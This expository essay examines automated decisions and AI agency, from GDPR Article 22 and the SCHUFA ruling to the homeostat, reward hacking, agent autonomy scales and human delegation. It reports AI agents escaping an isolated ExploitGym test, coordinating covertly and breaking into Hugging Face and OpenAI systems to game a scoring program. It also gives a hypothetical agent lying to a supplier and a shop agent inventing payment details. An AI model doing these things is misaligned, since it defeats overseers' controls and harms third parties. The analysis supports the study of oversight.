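European data-protection law regulates automated decisions according to their effects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

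The article protects only human beings, so it can cover the self-employed bookbinder but not a limited company that the same system refuses on the same figures. It is also uncertain whether having to pay for paper in advance affects her significantly enough for the article to apply. Refusing a loan is a clearer case, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

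Article 22 does not define a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to consider what counts as one in the case of a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit information to banks. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain how it arrived at the score and to delete data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

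In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU rejected this defence. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the lawyer Ruth Boardman concludes that the duties under the article therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

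On the CJEU's test, whether software has made a decision can depend entirely on what someone else does with its output. Suppose the wholesaler bought its risk estimates from an agency but set the threshold for refusing credit itself. If the agency estimated a customer's risk at 8 per cent, the wholesaler would grant credit with a threshold of 10.7 per cent and refuse it with a threshold of 7.4 per cent. The agency's calculation would be the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the wholesaler's staff discarded the estimate, but then the calculation would not count as a decision.

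The CJEU had a good reason to treat the credit score itself as a decision. If only the lender's refusal counted, the lender would owe the consumer an explanation but might be unable to give it, while the credit-scoring company, which knows how the score was produced, would owe none. But this reason concerns consumer protection, and it does little to show whether the scoring software decides in any sense that matters for agency.

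Under the *Pintarich* majority's test, the SCHUFA score would not be a decision, since nobody at the agency reached a conclusion about the consumer. The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the courts were answering different questions. The Australian court asked whether an official had used a statutory power, and his thinking is at least relevant to that. The European court asked whether someone needed protection from the effects of a score, which hardly depends on what anyone thought. In both cases the individual wanted the court to find that there was a decision, because a decision would have bound the tax office in *Pintarich* and gave the consumer rights against SCHUFA.

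### What follows from the legal label

In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU sent the consumer's case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring. The ruling's reasoning also applies beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data-protection commissioner published an opinion on the day of the judgment, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions that others make. If a hospital or employer relies heavily on a program's ranking, the ranking itself could therefore count as a decision, unless a human reviewer contributes enough to the outcome.

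The label matters in practice largely because a person affected by an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for a meaningful account of the logic behind it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used their rights of access to seek this information. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decision-making systems.

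In February 2025 the CJEU explained what an account of an automated decision must contain. In the case, a mobile-phone company had turned away an Austrian customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that providing a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

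The bookbinder, for example, might learn that she would have qualified without the late payment. That would be useful to her, but it wouldn't explain why the system accepted her one month and refused her the next. The manager had changed his estimate of the cost of a default, while her data stayed the same. An explanation that varies only her data treats his choice as if it were fixed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presents as a simplification. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the present rule as a general ban with exceptions and the proposal as a move away from that ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also sees the present rule as a ban that the proposal would abandon. AK Europa and EDRi are interest groups, but the CJEU had also read Article 22 as a prohibition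 in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it.

The member states were more cautious than the Commission. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, their first compromise draft in the Council of the EU no longer contained the change to Article 22. But a draft of May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) still addresses the exception for contracts. A recital in that draft, a passage that explains a law without laying down a rule, states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. Without this statement, one might doubt that automating the comparison of 8 per cent with 10.7 per cent is ever "necessary" for a contract, since a clerk could make it in a few seconds.

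The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides adopt a common text, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording.

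## Systems that learn and choose their own steps

The rules in the wholesaler's reordering program and credit system stay the same until a person changes them, so neither can meet Perry's requirement to try another way when it fails and keep what works. Some machines meet it by changing their own rules, and others by working out the steps to a goal as they go.

### A machine that changes its own rule

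In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist Ashby asked how a nervous system could be a mechanism and still improve with experience. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, spit at it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. Ashby looked for a mechanism that could improve like this without anyone specifying the improvement, and built one called the homeostat.

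The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. The effect of a current depended on the settings for its direction and strength. With some combinations of settings, a magnet that the operator pushed aside returned to the centre, but with others the magnets swung away faster and faster.

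So far this is ordinary feedback, like that of the reordering program. Ashby added a stepping switch to each unit. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, which gave the settings different values. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four units had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

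In the simplest demonstration, a single unit fed its current back into itself. The operator reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet outward. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to work. After another reversal, the switch went through three useless values before it reached one that worked. In another test, the operator tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication Ashby had not thought of when he built the machine. The units became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a stable combination. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the combination had been stable only with the fibre in place.

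Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot connected the wrong way round to an aircraft's controls. When the aircraft rolls slightly to the right, this autopilot keeps rolling it further to the right. A homeostat would do the same, but only until the roll was large enough to move its switches.

The wholesaler could add a second loop of this kind to the reordering program. Suppose that k, the fraction of the shortage that the program orders, is 2.5, and that the supplier takes back surplus boxes. Whenever the stock leaves the range the manager chose, from 100 to 900, the program draws a new k at random. The stock goes from 300 to 780 and then to 60, so the program makes a draw. If it draws 2.5 again, the stock rises to 1,140 and the program draws once more. If it draws 0.5, a value nobody chose, the next counts are 260, 360 and 410, and the stock settles at 460.

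The program arguably still follows a single rule, only a longer one. Ashby made much the same point about his homeostat. If the positions of its switches are counted among its variables, the homeostat has one permanent pattern of behaviour, like the autopilot, and its rule appears to change only when one looks at the magnets alone. This is true of every learning system, because something has to determine when and how the rest changes. The two machines still differ, because only the homeostat recovers from wrong wiring.

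The homeostat also meets Perry's demand, in a crude way. It keeps a setting that works, but it can't distinguish a setting that almost works from a hopeless one. If ten connections each had an even chance of being right, and all ten had to be right at once, finding a working setting at random would take about 1,000 attempts on average. With thirty connections, it would take about a billion.

### How training changes behaviour

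A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them through many small corrections, because random guessing would never find good values for so many numbers. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks and a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

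A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how this works. Suppose that the model has an offer from one paper supplier and can either accept it or ask a second supplier for a price. The probability that it asks is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

If w is 0, this is 50 per cent. Whenever the model asks, the procedure changes the weight by the following formula:

new w = w + score × (1 − p)

If asking earns a score of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of asking next time rises to 62 per cent. Two more successes raise it to 71 and then 76 per cent, without anyone having to specify that a second offer is useful. If asking earns nothing, w does not change. When the model accepts the first offer, the procedure lowers w by score × p, so success makes accepting more likely.

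The procedure responds only to the score. If the scoring program checks the price of an order but not whether the paper arrives, an order from a cheap firm that never delivers gets the full score, and training makes such orders more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which a trained system repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

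As with the homeostat, people choose how the rule changes, and the training process determines the rule itself. But they know less about the result. Ashby could have listed every setting on his switches, whereas nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights what it will do in a new situation. This leaves open whether a goal that comes out of training belongs to the system, and whether such learning is enough for agency.

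The language model in the wholesaler's AI agent was trained before the firm bought it, and its weights usually stay the same while it works. The agent can still write a note that a supplier delivers late and read it a week later. The note changes what the agent does next without changing the model's weights, much as a new stock figure changes the reordering program's next order.

The credit system could also learn, if the firm updated its estimates every year. Suppose 40 more customers with the bookbinder's record receive credit and 16 of them never pay. The estimated risk rises from 32/400, or 8 per cent, to 48/440, or 10.9 per cent. This is above the threshold of 10.7 per cent, so the system now refuses everyone with that record. The firm then gets no new data on whether such customers pay, so its yearly updates cannot correct the estimate if the 16 defaults were bad luck.

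### How an AI agent chooses its steps

The purchasing agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, calls such a program a scaffold in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The scaffold gives the model access to other software, known as tools, and runs the loop in which the model uses them.

Suppose the warehouse holds 300 boxes on the first of the month and customers buy 20 a day. The manager instructs the agent to keep the firm supplied for thirty days as cheaply as possible and to spend no more than 7,500 euros. The scaffold passes these instructions to the model with a list of tools for looking up the stock, sending emails and placing orders.

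The model first produces a plan to get prices and buy 300 more boxes before the stock runs out on the fifteenth, because the firm will need 600. The model can produce only text, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names the email tool and includes the message. The scaffold sends the message and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next.

One supplier offers boxes at 21 euros with delivery in three days. Another charges 18 euros but can't deliver until the twelfth. That is early enough, so the agent orders 300 boxes from the cheaper supplier for 5,400 euros. On the tenth, this supplier writes that the delivery will be a week late, on the nineteenth. The warehouse would then be empty for four days, in which customers would have bought 80 boxes. The agent orders 80 from the more expensive supplier for 1,680 euros, and they arrive on the thirteenth. The total is 7,080 euros,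 which is within the budget.

The manager set the task and the budget, and programmers chose the tools and built the loop, but nobody had written a rule for splitting an order when a lorry is late. The agent decided which suppliers to ask, what to write to them, how many steps to take and when to change the plan.

How strictly the budget limits the agent depends on where the firm sets the limit. If the ordering tool rejects any order that takes the total above 7,500 euros, the agent can't overspend with that tool. If the limit appears only in the manager's instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows them. Other limits may not be stated anywhere. The agent could get a lower price by falsely telling the more expensive supplier that a competitor had offered 15 euros, a lie the manager neither requested nor prohibited.

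### Scales of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, rank systems by how much their developers let the model decide what the program does. Their scale has five levels, shown here with examples from the wholesaler.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example at the wholesaler |
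|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The whole flow | A program prints a summary of a supplier's email |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path | A program sorts emails into offers and complaints |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the details it receives | Which functions the program performs | A program fills in and sends a price request |
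| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The purchasing agent |
| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | Nothing | An agent programs its own link to a new supplier's website |

Rammert's scale of activity and the newer scale give quite different results. The credit system ranks near the bottom of Rammert's scale. On the newer scale, it is a router if a trained model produces the credit score, because the score sends each application down one of two paths. The reordering program is at least reactive on Rammert's scale, but it has no place on the newer one because it contains no trained model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have proposed several such scales and don't yet agree on the levels.

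Their definition of the top level is inconsistent. The text describes a fully autonomous system as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale leaves out that phrase. On the scale's looser wording, a programming assistant that writes and runs code on an isolated computer would be fully autonomous, though it might do far less damage than a multi-step agent with access to a firm's bank account. One therefore has to know what a system's choices can affect as well as how many choices it has.

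Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks grow as people give up control, and that nobody should build systems at the highest level of autonomy. The first claim seems plausible as a general tendency, but they base it on a review of products and earlier writing, and did not measure harm at each level.

### How much work agents can complete

None of these levels shows how well an agent does its work. The most widely used measure of that is the 50 per cent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

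chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, an agent would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

According to METR, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unaided, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results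 on the rest.

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had reached about five. METR's Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, treats the 12 hours as a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set contains few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models were already solving nearly everything else. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

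METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

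Figures from ordinary work are lower than those from METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely with the type of work. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 35 per cent for launching them.

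These figures imply that the tasks OpenAI's agents had even odds of completing in October were no longer than about four hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for a model released in February. The technology writer Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated its own figures. But METR gives a good reason to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge that nobody has written down. A METR task is more like comparing two paper prices than judging whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt. Even so, agents are improving, and doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

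### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit faults in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, or flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

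Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, with access to OpenAI's records, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but a published paper on ExploitGym indicated that a flag counted only if the agent had obtained it through the intended weakness. Many agents had tasks for which this was impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program, which required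 knowing how it worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how a flag had been obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

OpenAI had set the goal, a passing score, but had not asked for any of the steps that followed. The agents had to satisfy the scoring program to pass, so they looked for information about it and broke into other systems to get it. None of this requires malice. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. Information, access and help are useful for almost any difficult goal, so an agent that chooses its own steps may seek them whatever its task is. The lie about a competitor's price would be a small example of this.

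The reasoning that the agents wrote before acting shows that some of them noticed the problem. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. Others refused to take part. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents worked hard to deceive the scoring program but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not describe what caused the behaviour. The investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motive is therefore less certain than the scale of the attack.

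One can also read the incident as a failure of configuration and training, and OpenAI provides much of the evidence for this. The company ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products, and without its monitoring system, which would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who responded to an outage in July didn't know how significant these findings were.

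The tasks and the training made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no safe way to give up. During an earlier training run, attempts to cheat by probing the computer systems had become more common, and training had reinforced them. This training worked by the same kind of update as in the toy model, with a score that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

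On this reading, OpenAI set up a machine badly and it did damage, as a crane might. The bad setup explains why the behaviour was likely and why nothing stopped it. But the attack still wasn't something a person did with a tool, because nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target or chosen the steps. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The homeostat's operator hadn't chosen its final setting either, but Ashby had built every setting it could reach.

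If training was part of the cause, different training should change the behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, modelled on the July incident, that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without the usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, again pursues what an automated grader would reward and neglects what the user wanted.

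## Handing tasks and authority to a system

The manager who tells the purchasing agent to keep the warehouse supplied gives it a task and the authority to spend the firm's money. Baird and Maruping call this delegation, the transfer of a task to another party with some authority over how to do it. Their framework dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but researchers have since applied it to language models.

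### From using software to delegating to it

Theories of IT use assume that a person opens a program, so they explain little about a purchasing agent that can order 7,080 euros' worth of paper in a month without the manager ever looking at the agent. Baird and Maruping therefore study the human and the artifact as a pair, and ask what each hands over to the other and under what conditions.

They count four types of artifact as agentic. Reflexive artifacts respond to an event, as automatic brakes do. Supervisory ones detect departures from a goal and correct them. Anticipatory ones predict what a person will need, and prescriptive ones recommend an action or take it. The reordering program seems to be supervisory and the purchasing agent prescriptive. The spreadsheet fits none of these types because it does nothing until the clerk uses it.

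*Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (Svensson and Keller, 2024) describes a framework in which a delegator hands a task to a proxy. Each party has endowments, preferences and a role.

| | Meaning | The manager | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments | Assets and capabilities | Knows the customers and controls the budget | Has a trained model and access to the stock records, and compares offers quickly |
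| Preferences | Goals and ways of deciding | Wants low costs but also likes an old supplier, and relies partly on intuition | Has the goal in its instructions and whatever tendencies training left in the model |
| Role | Delegator or proxy | Delegator | Proxy, at least at first |

Delegation starts with appraisal, when one party assesses what the other can do. The manager might let the agent propose orders for a month and compare them with the clerk's. The next step is distribution, the transfer of rights and responsibilities, with or without negotiation. The manager gives the agent the right to choose suppliers and attaches a rule, the monthly limit of 7,500 euros. The two then have to coordinate, which means someone monitors progress and updates the rules. Coordination takes time, and it goes badly if the parties don't have the same knowledge. If the manager has heard that a paper mill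 will close in August and hasn't told the agent, the agent may plan around deliveries that won't come.

The spending limit matters when something goes wrong. By the tenth of the month the agent had spent 7,080 euros. Suppose that on the sixteenth the cheaper supplier cancels its 300 boxes and promises to refund the 5,400 euros next month. The 80 boxes from the other supplier will last until the nineteenth, so the firm needs 220 more for the remaining eleven days. At 21 euros each, they cost 4,620 euros and would bring the month's spending to 11,700. That is 4,200 euros over the limit, which the agent is not allowed to exceed, so it writes to the manager. He can approve the order, since the refund will more than cover the excess, or he can let the paper run out. The outcome will affect his next appraisal of the agent.

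This exception went smoothly because the manager had set a clear limit. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, recommends that firms write such limits into a "delegation contract", an internal record of what the system may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and ask, and when someone must reapprove the whole arrangement. He also distinguishes authority from permission, which he uses to mean technical access. The purchasing agent might have authority to spend 7,500 euros and a password that lets it spend 50,000. Holmström illustrates the contract with a customer billing desk but offers no data showing that firms with such contracts have fewer failures.

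### When the system hands work to people

An artifact can also delegate to a human. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes the framework as covering both smaller decisions and exceptions that artifacts pass back to people. Exceptions are the weaker example of this. The manager never authorized the agent to spend more than 7,500 euros, so when it asks him about the extra 4,200, it isn't returning any authority he gave it.

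The agent comes closer to delegating when it finds a delivery note that doesn't match the stock record and asks a warehouse worker to count the boxes, since a program has then assigned a person a new task. But the worker counts the boxes because the manager told her to follow the agent's requests, so the agent's authority over her comes from him.

The ride-hailing company Uber uses software to assign work to people on a large scale. Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025), in *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, analysed patents and interviewed drivers and passengers. They found that many algorithms together delegate to many people, and that the algorithms need human inputs to do this. They argue that this challenges theories that credit algorithms with unprecedented autonomy. Patents are imperfect evidence because a company may not use everything it patents, but the interviews provide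 a separate source. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, add that delegation from AI to people creates tensions that economists' usual remedies for conflicts between principals and agents don't cover. For example, if an AI system sends a warehouse worker to count boxes five times a day, she may not know whom to complain to.

Software can delegate tasks better than people can. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI system share a classification task. Together they could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to pass to the people. When the people chose, they did badly, even though they tried to follow the strategy they had been given, because they misjudged which cases they could handle themselves.

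A made-up example shows why it matters who hands tasks to whom. Suppose a program classifies 100 invoices. It gets all 70 of the easy ones right and 15 of the 30 that it marks as uncertain, for a total of 85. If a clerk who is right only 70 per cent of the time takes over the uncertain ones, she gets 21 right, which raises the total to 91. If she instead starts with all 100 and passes 30 at random to the program, she gets 49 of her 70 right and the program gets about 25 of its 30 right. The total is then about 74, which is worse than the program alone.

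A simple system is enough for all of this. The wholesaler could add a rule to its credit system that sends every customer with a risk between 7.4 and 10.7 per cent to a clerk. The system would then delegate difficult cases to a human, although the only change would be that it compares a number with two thresholds instead of one.

### How much people want to hand over

Research on what leads people to delegate is still fairly new. *To Delegate or Not to Delegate* (Strunk, Banh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 articles. Several later studies examined how much people would hand over.

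In *From Whether to How Much*, a study she calls exploratory, Mihale-Wilson (2025) had 272 participants evaluate 23 everyday scenarios and found that they chose partial delegation most often. The most common choice may not have had a majority, since 34 per cent can be enough when there are three options, and people often pick a middle option when a questionnaire offers one. Still, the result is a good reason to ask how much people would delegate as well as whether they would.

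For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" to "the entire amount". People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. They wanted to delegate more if they trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared a less fulfilling life. Privacy concerns made no difference after controlling for the other factors.

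Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or have the last word. Their data show more support for staying involved than for having the last word. Among the written answers about how the AI should do a task, 66.2 per cent asked it to help or work alongside the person, 48.0 per cent asked it to act or produce the result itself, and only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. An answer could count in several categories, and some people who want a veto may not have thought to mention it. The survey also asked about imagined agents, and people may feel differently after a real one makes a mistake.

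Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students on a Swedish information-systems course who had used ChatGPT for programming, including in one assignment that required it. The students handed tasks to the chatbot, sometimes after negotiating how it should do them. The researchers found no transfer of rights or responsibilities from the chatbot to the students, though it did occasionally ask for clarification. Students found it less tiring to check its code than to write their own, but some worried that they were becoming lazy. They also had to repeat details about their project that the chatbot had lost, and suggest a new approach when it kept proposing the same failed solutions.

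The students became more willing to delegate after the chatbot had done well. This is weak support for treating software as an agent, because people also go back to a drill that works, though Svensson and Keller take it as confirmation of the framework. The reminders and negotiations are better evidence that "delegating" to software describes something that "using" it leaves out. The interviewer had taught part of the course, and the chatbots were much less capable than current agents, so the one-way pattern may not hold today.

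### Whether the system stayed within its authority

Someone who delegates a task also cares how it gets done. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) introduces the term "delegation fidelity" for how closely users think an AI's behaviour matched what they believe they authorised. The article argues that fidelity depends on clear instructions, a system suited to the task, controls users can see, and ways to fix mistakes. It proposes an index for measuring the quality of a delegation but reports no measurements.

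Perceived fidelity can be high even when the agent has behaved badly. If the purchasing agent gets a discount by inventing a competitor's offer, the manager sees a cheap order within the budget and is satisfied. He might object if he read the emails. But he never prohibited lying, so the agent may not have exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face incident counted how often an agent went beyond its authorised target. Such a count is possible when someone has defined the target, but a business rarely defines every method its staff may use, because it expects them to know that some are unacceptable.

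An agent can also do its job badly while staying within its authority. Wheeler and colleagues mention an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost, and let customers talk it into unwarranted discounts. Setting prices was presumably part of its job, so a spending limit alone would not have prevented the losses.

### Why approval may not be a decision

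A firm that worries about its agent can require a manager to approve every order. Suppose the agent proposes 50 orders a day and one is a mistake. To check an order properly, the manager has to look at the stock, the sales forecast and the other offers, which takes ten minutes. Fifty checks would take 500 minutes, more than an eight-hour day. If he spends ten seconds on each, he finishes in just over eight minutes. Since 49 of the orders are fine, he can approve everything unread and still be right 98 per cent of the time.

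The firm can't tell from the manager's approval rate whether he is deciding, because a careful manager would also approve 49 orders out of 50 if only one were bad. The firm could test this by adding some known mistakes to the queue. If he stops 3 out of 20, his review changes the outcome for only 15 per cent of the bad orders, and the agent's proposal determines the outcome for the rest, regardless of who signs them.

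A field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, described by Holmström, provides evidence that people miss such mistakes. Using GPT-4 made management consultants faster and improved their work on tasks the model could handle, but it made them less likely to be correct on a managerial task beyond its abilities. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might well manage that task. Consultants may still have difficulty telling the two kinds of task apart, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

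Explanations don't reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. According to Wheeler and colleagues' review of earlier research, they can make people rely more on AI recommendations without making the joint decisions more accurate, particularly when people follow wrong advice. Designs that force people to think for themselves, for instance by asking for their own answer first, can reduce over-reliance, but people find them less convenient or satisfying.

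People also reject good advice. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed humans. Clinicians, by contrast, adopted some parts of an AI's treatment recommendations and rejected or postponed others. Human review is therefore not always a formality, but its value depends on whether the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones. One of Svensson and Keller's students said he had wasted a lot of time on code that he didn't understand well enough to check.

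Most of this evidence is about advice, which a person still has to act on, and less is about agents that act for themselves. In one experiment that Wheeler and colleagues cite, 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how closely people's trust matched the agent's reliability and how well person and agent performed together.

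Holmström attributes over-reliance more to how firms organise work than to careless individuals. If sending the agent's email takes one click and checking it means opening three other programs, most people will send it unchecked. Colleagues who receive the result then assume that someone has already checked it. Holmström gives no measurements to support this argument, but it is consistent with *Pintarich*, in which the tax officer never read the letter his computer sent.

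The manager could instead spend 50 minutes a day reviewing only the five largest orders, which would give him time to decide on each. For the other 45, he would have decided only on a policy, like the manager who set the threshold for the credit system.

### Does delegating to something make it an agent?

Factory workers in British industrial towns once paid a "knocker-up" to tap on their windows in the morning, a job that alarm clocks later took over. A woman who relies on an alarm clock considers whether it keeps good time, sets it for half past six, checks that it is on before she goes to sleep, and buys another if it fails. She appraises, distributes and coordinates, and she learns from the outcome. The clock is an agent only in the sense that it makes a causal difference, yet she would act in much the same way if it were an agent in a fuller sense.

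Baird and Maruping could accept this, since they write that delegation has always been central to how people interact with IT artifacts. By that standard, the clerk delegates subtraction to her spreadsheet. They call an artifact agentic if it can take on rights and responsibilities for a task with ambiguous requirements and an uncertain outcome. The clock's owner leaves it nothing to work out. The purchasing agent fits the definition much better because it has to choose suppliers and change its plan when a delivery fails.

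But the evidence for this difference comes from how the agent works, not from the manager's decision to delegate. Delegating purchasing to a program that picked suppliers at random would not make the program any more of an agent. The reflexive type also makes it harder to separate agents from tools, because if brakes that respond to an obstacle are agentic, we need an argument for excluding a clock that responds to the time.

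The framework also requires the proxy to accept responsibility, as the knocker-up did. He could turn a customer away, but once he agreed, he owed her a tap on the window. If he overslept and she lost a day's pay, she could demand her money back. A language model can also turn down a task, as in Svensson and Keller's example of a model that refuses to write a computer virus. In this respect the purchasing agent is more like the knocker-up than the clock, because it can refuse.

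But agreeing to the task doesn't make the agent owe anyone anything. If the paper runs out, the manager can change the agent's instructions or replace it, but he can't withhold wages it doesn't earn, and he will have to explain the failure to his own boss. Svensson and Keller likewise note that a model can be responsible for carrying out a task while people usually hold the human ultimately responsible. "Accepting responsibility" is therefore literal only in the sense that the task is now the agent's job. Whether software could be answerable in a stronger sense is a separate moral and legal question.

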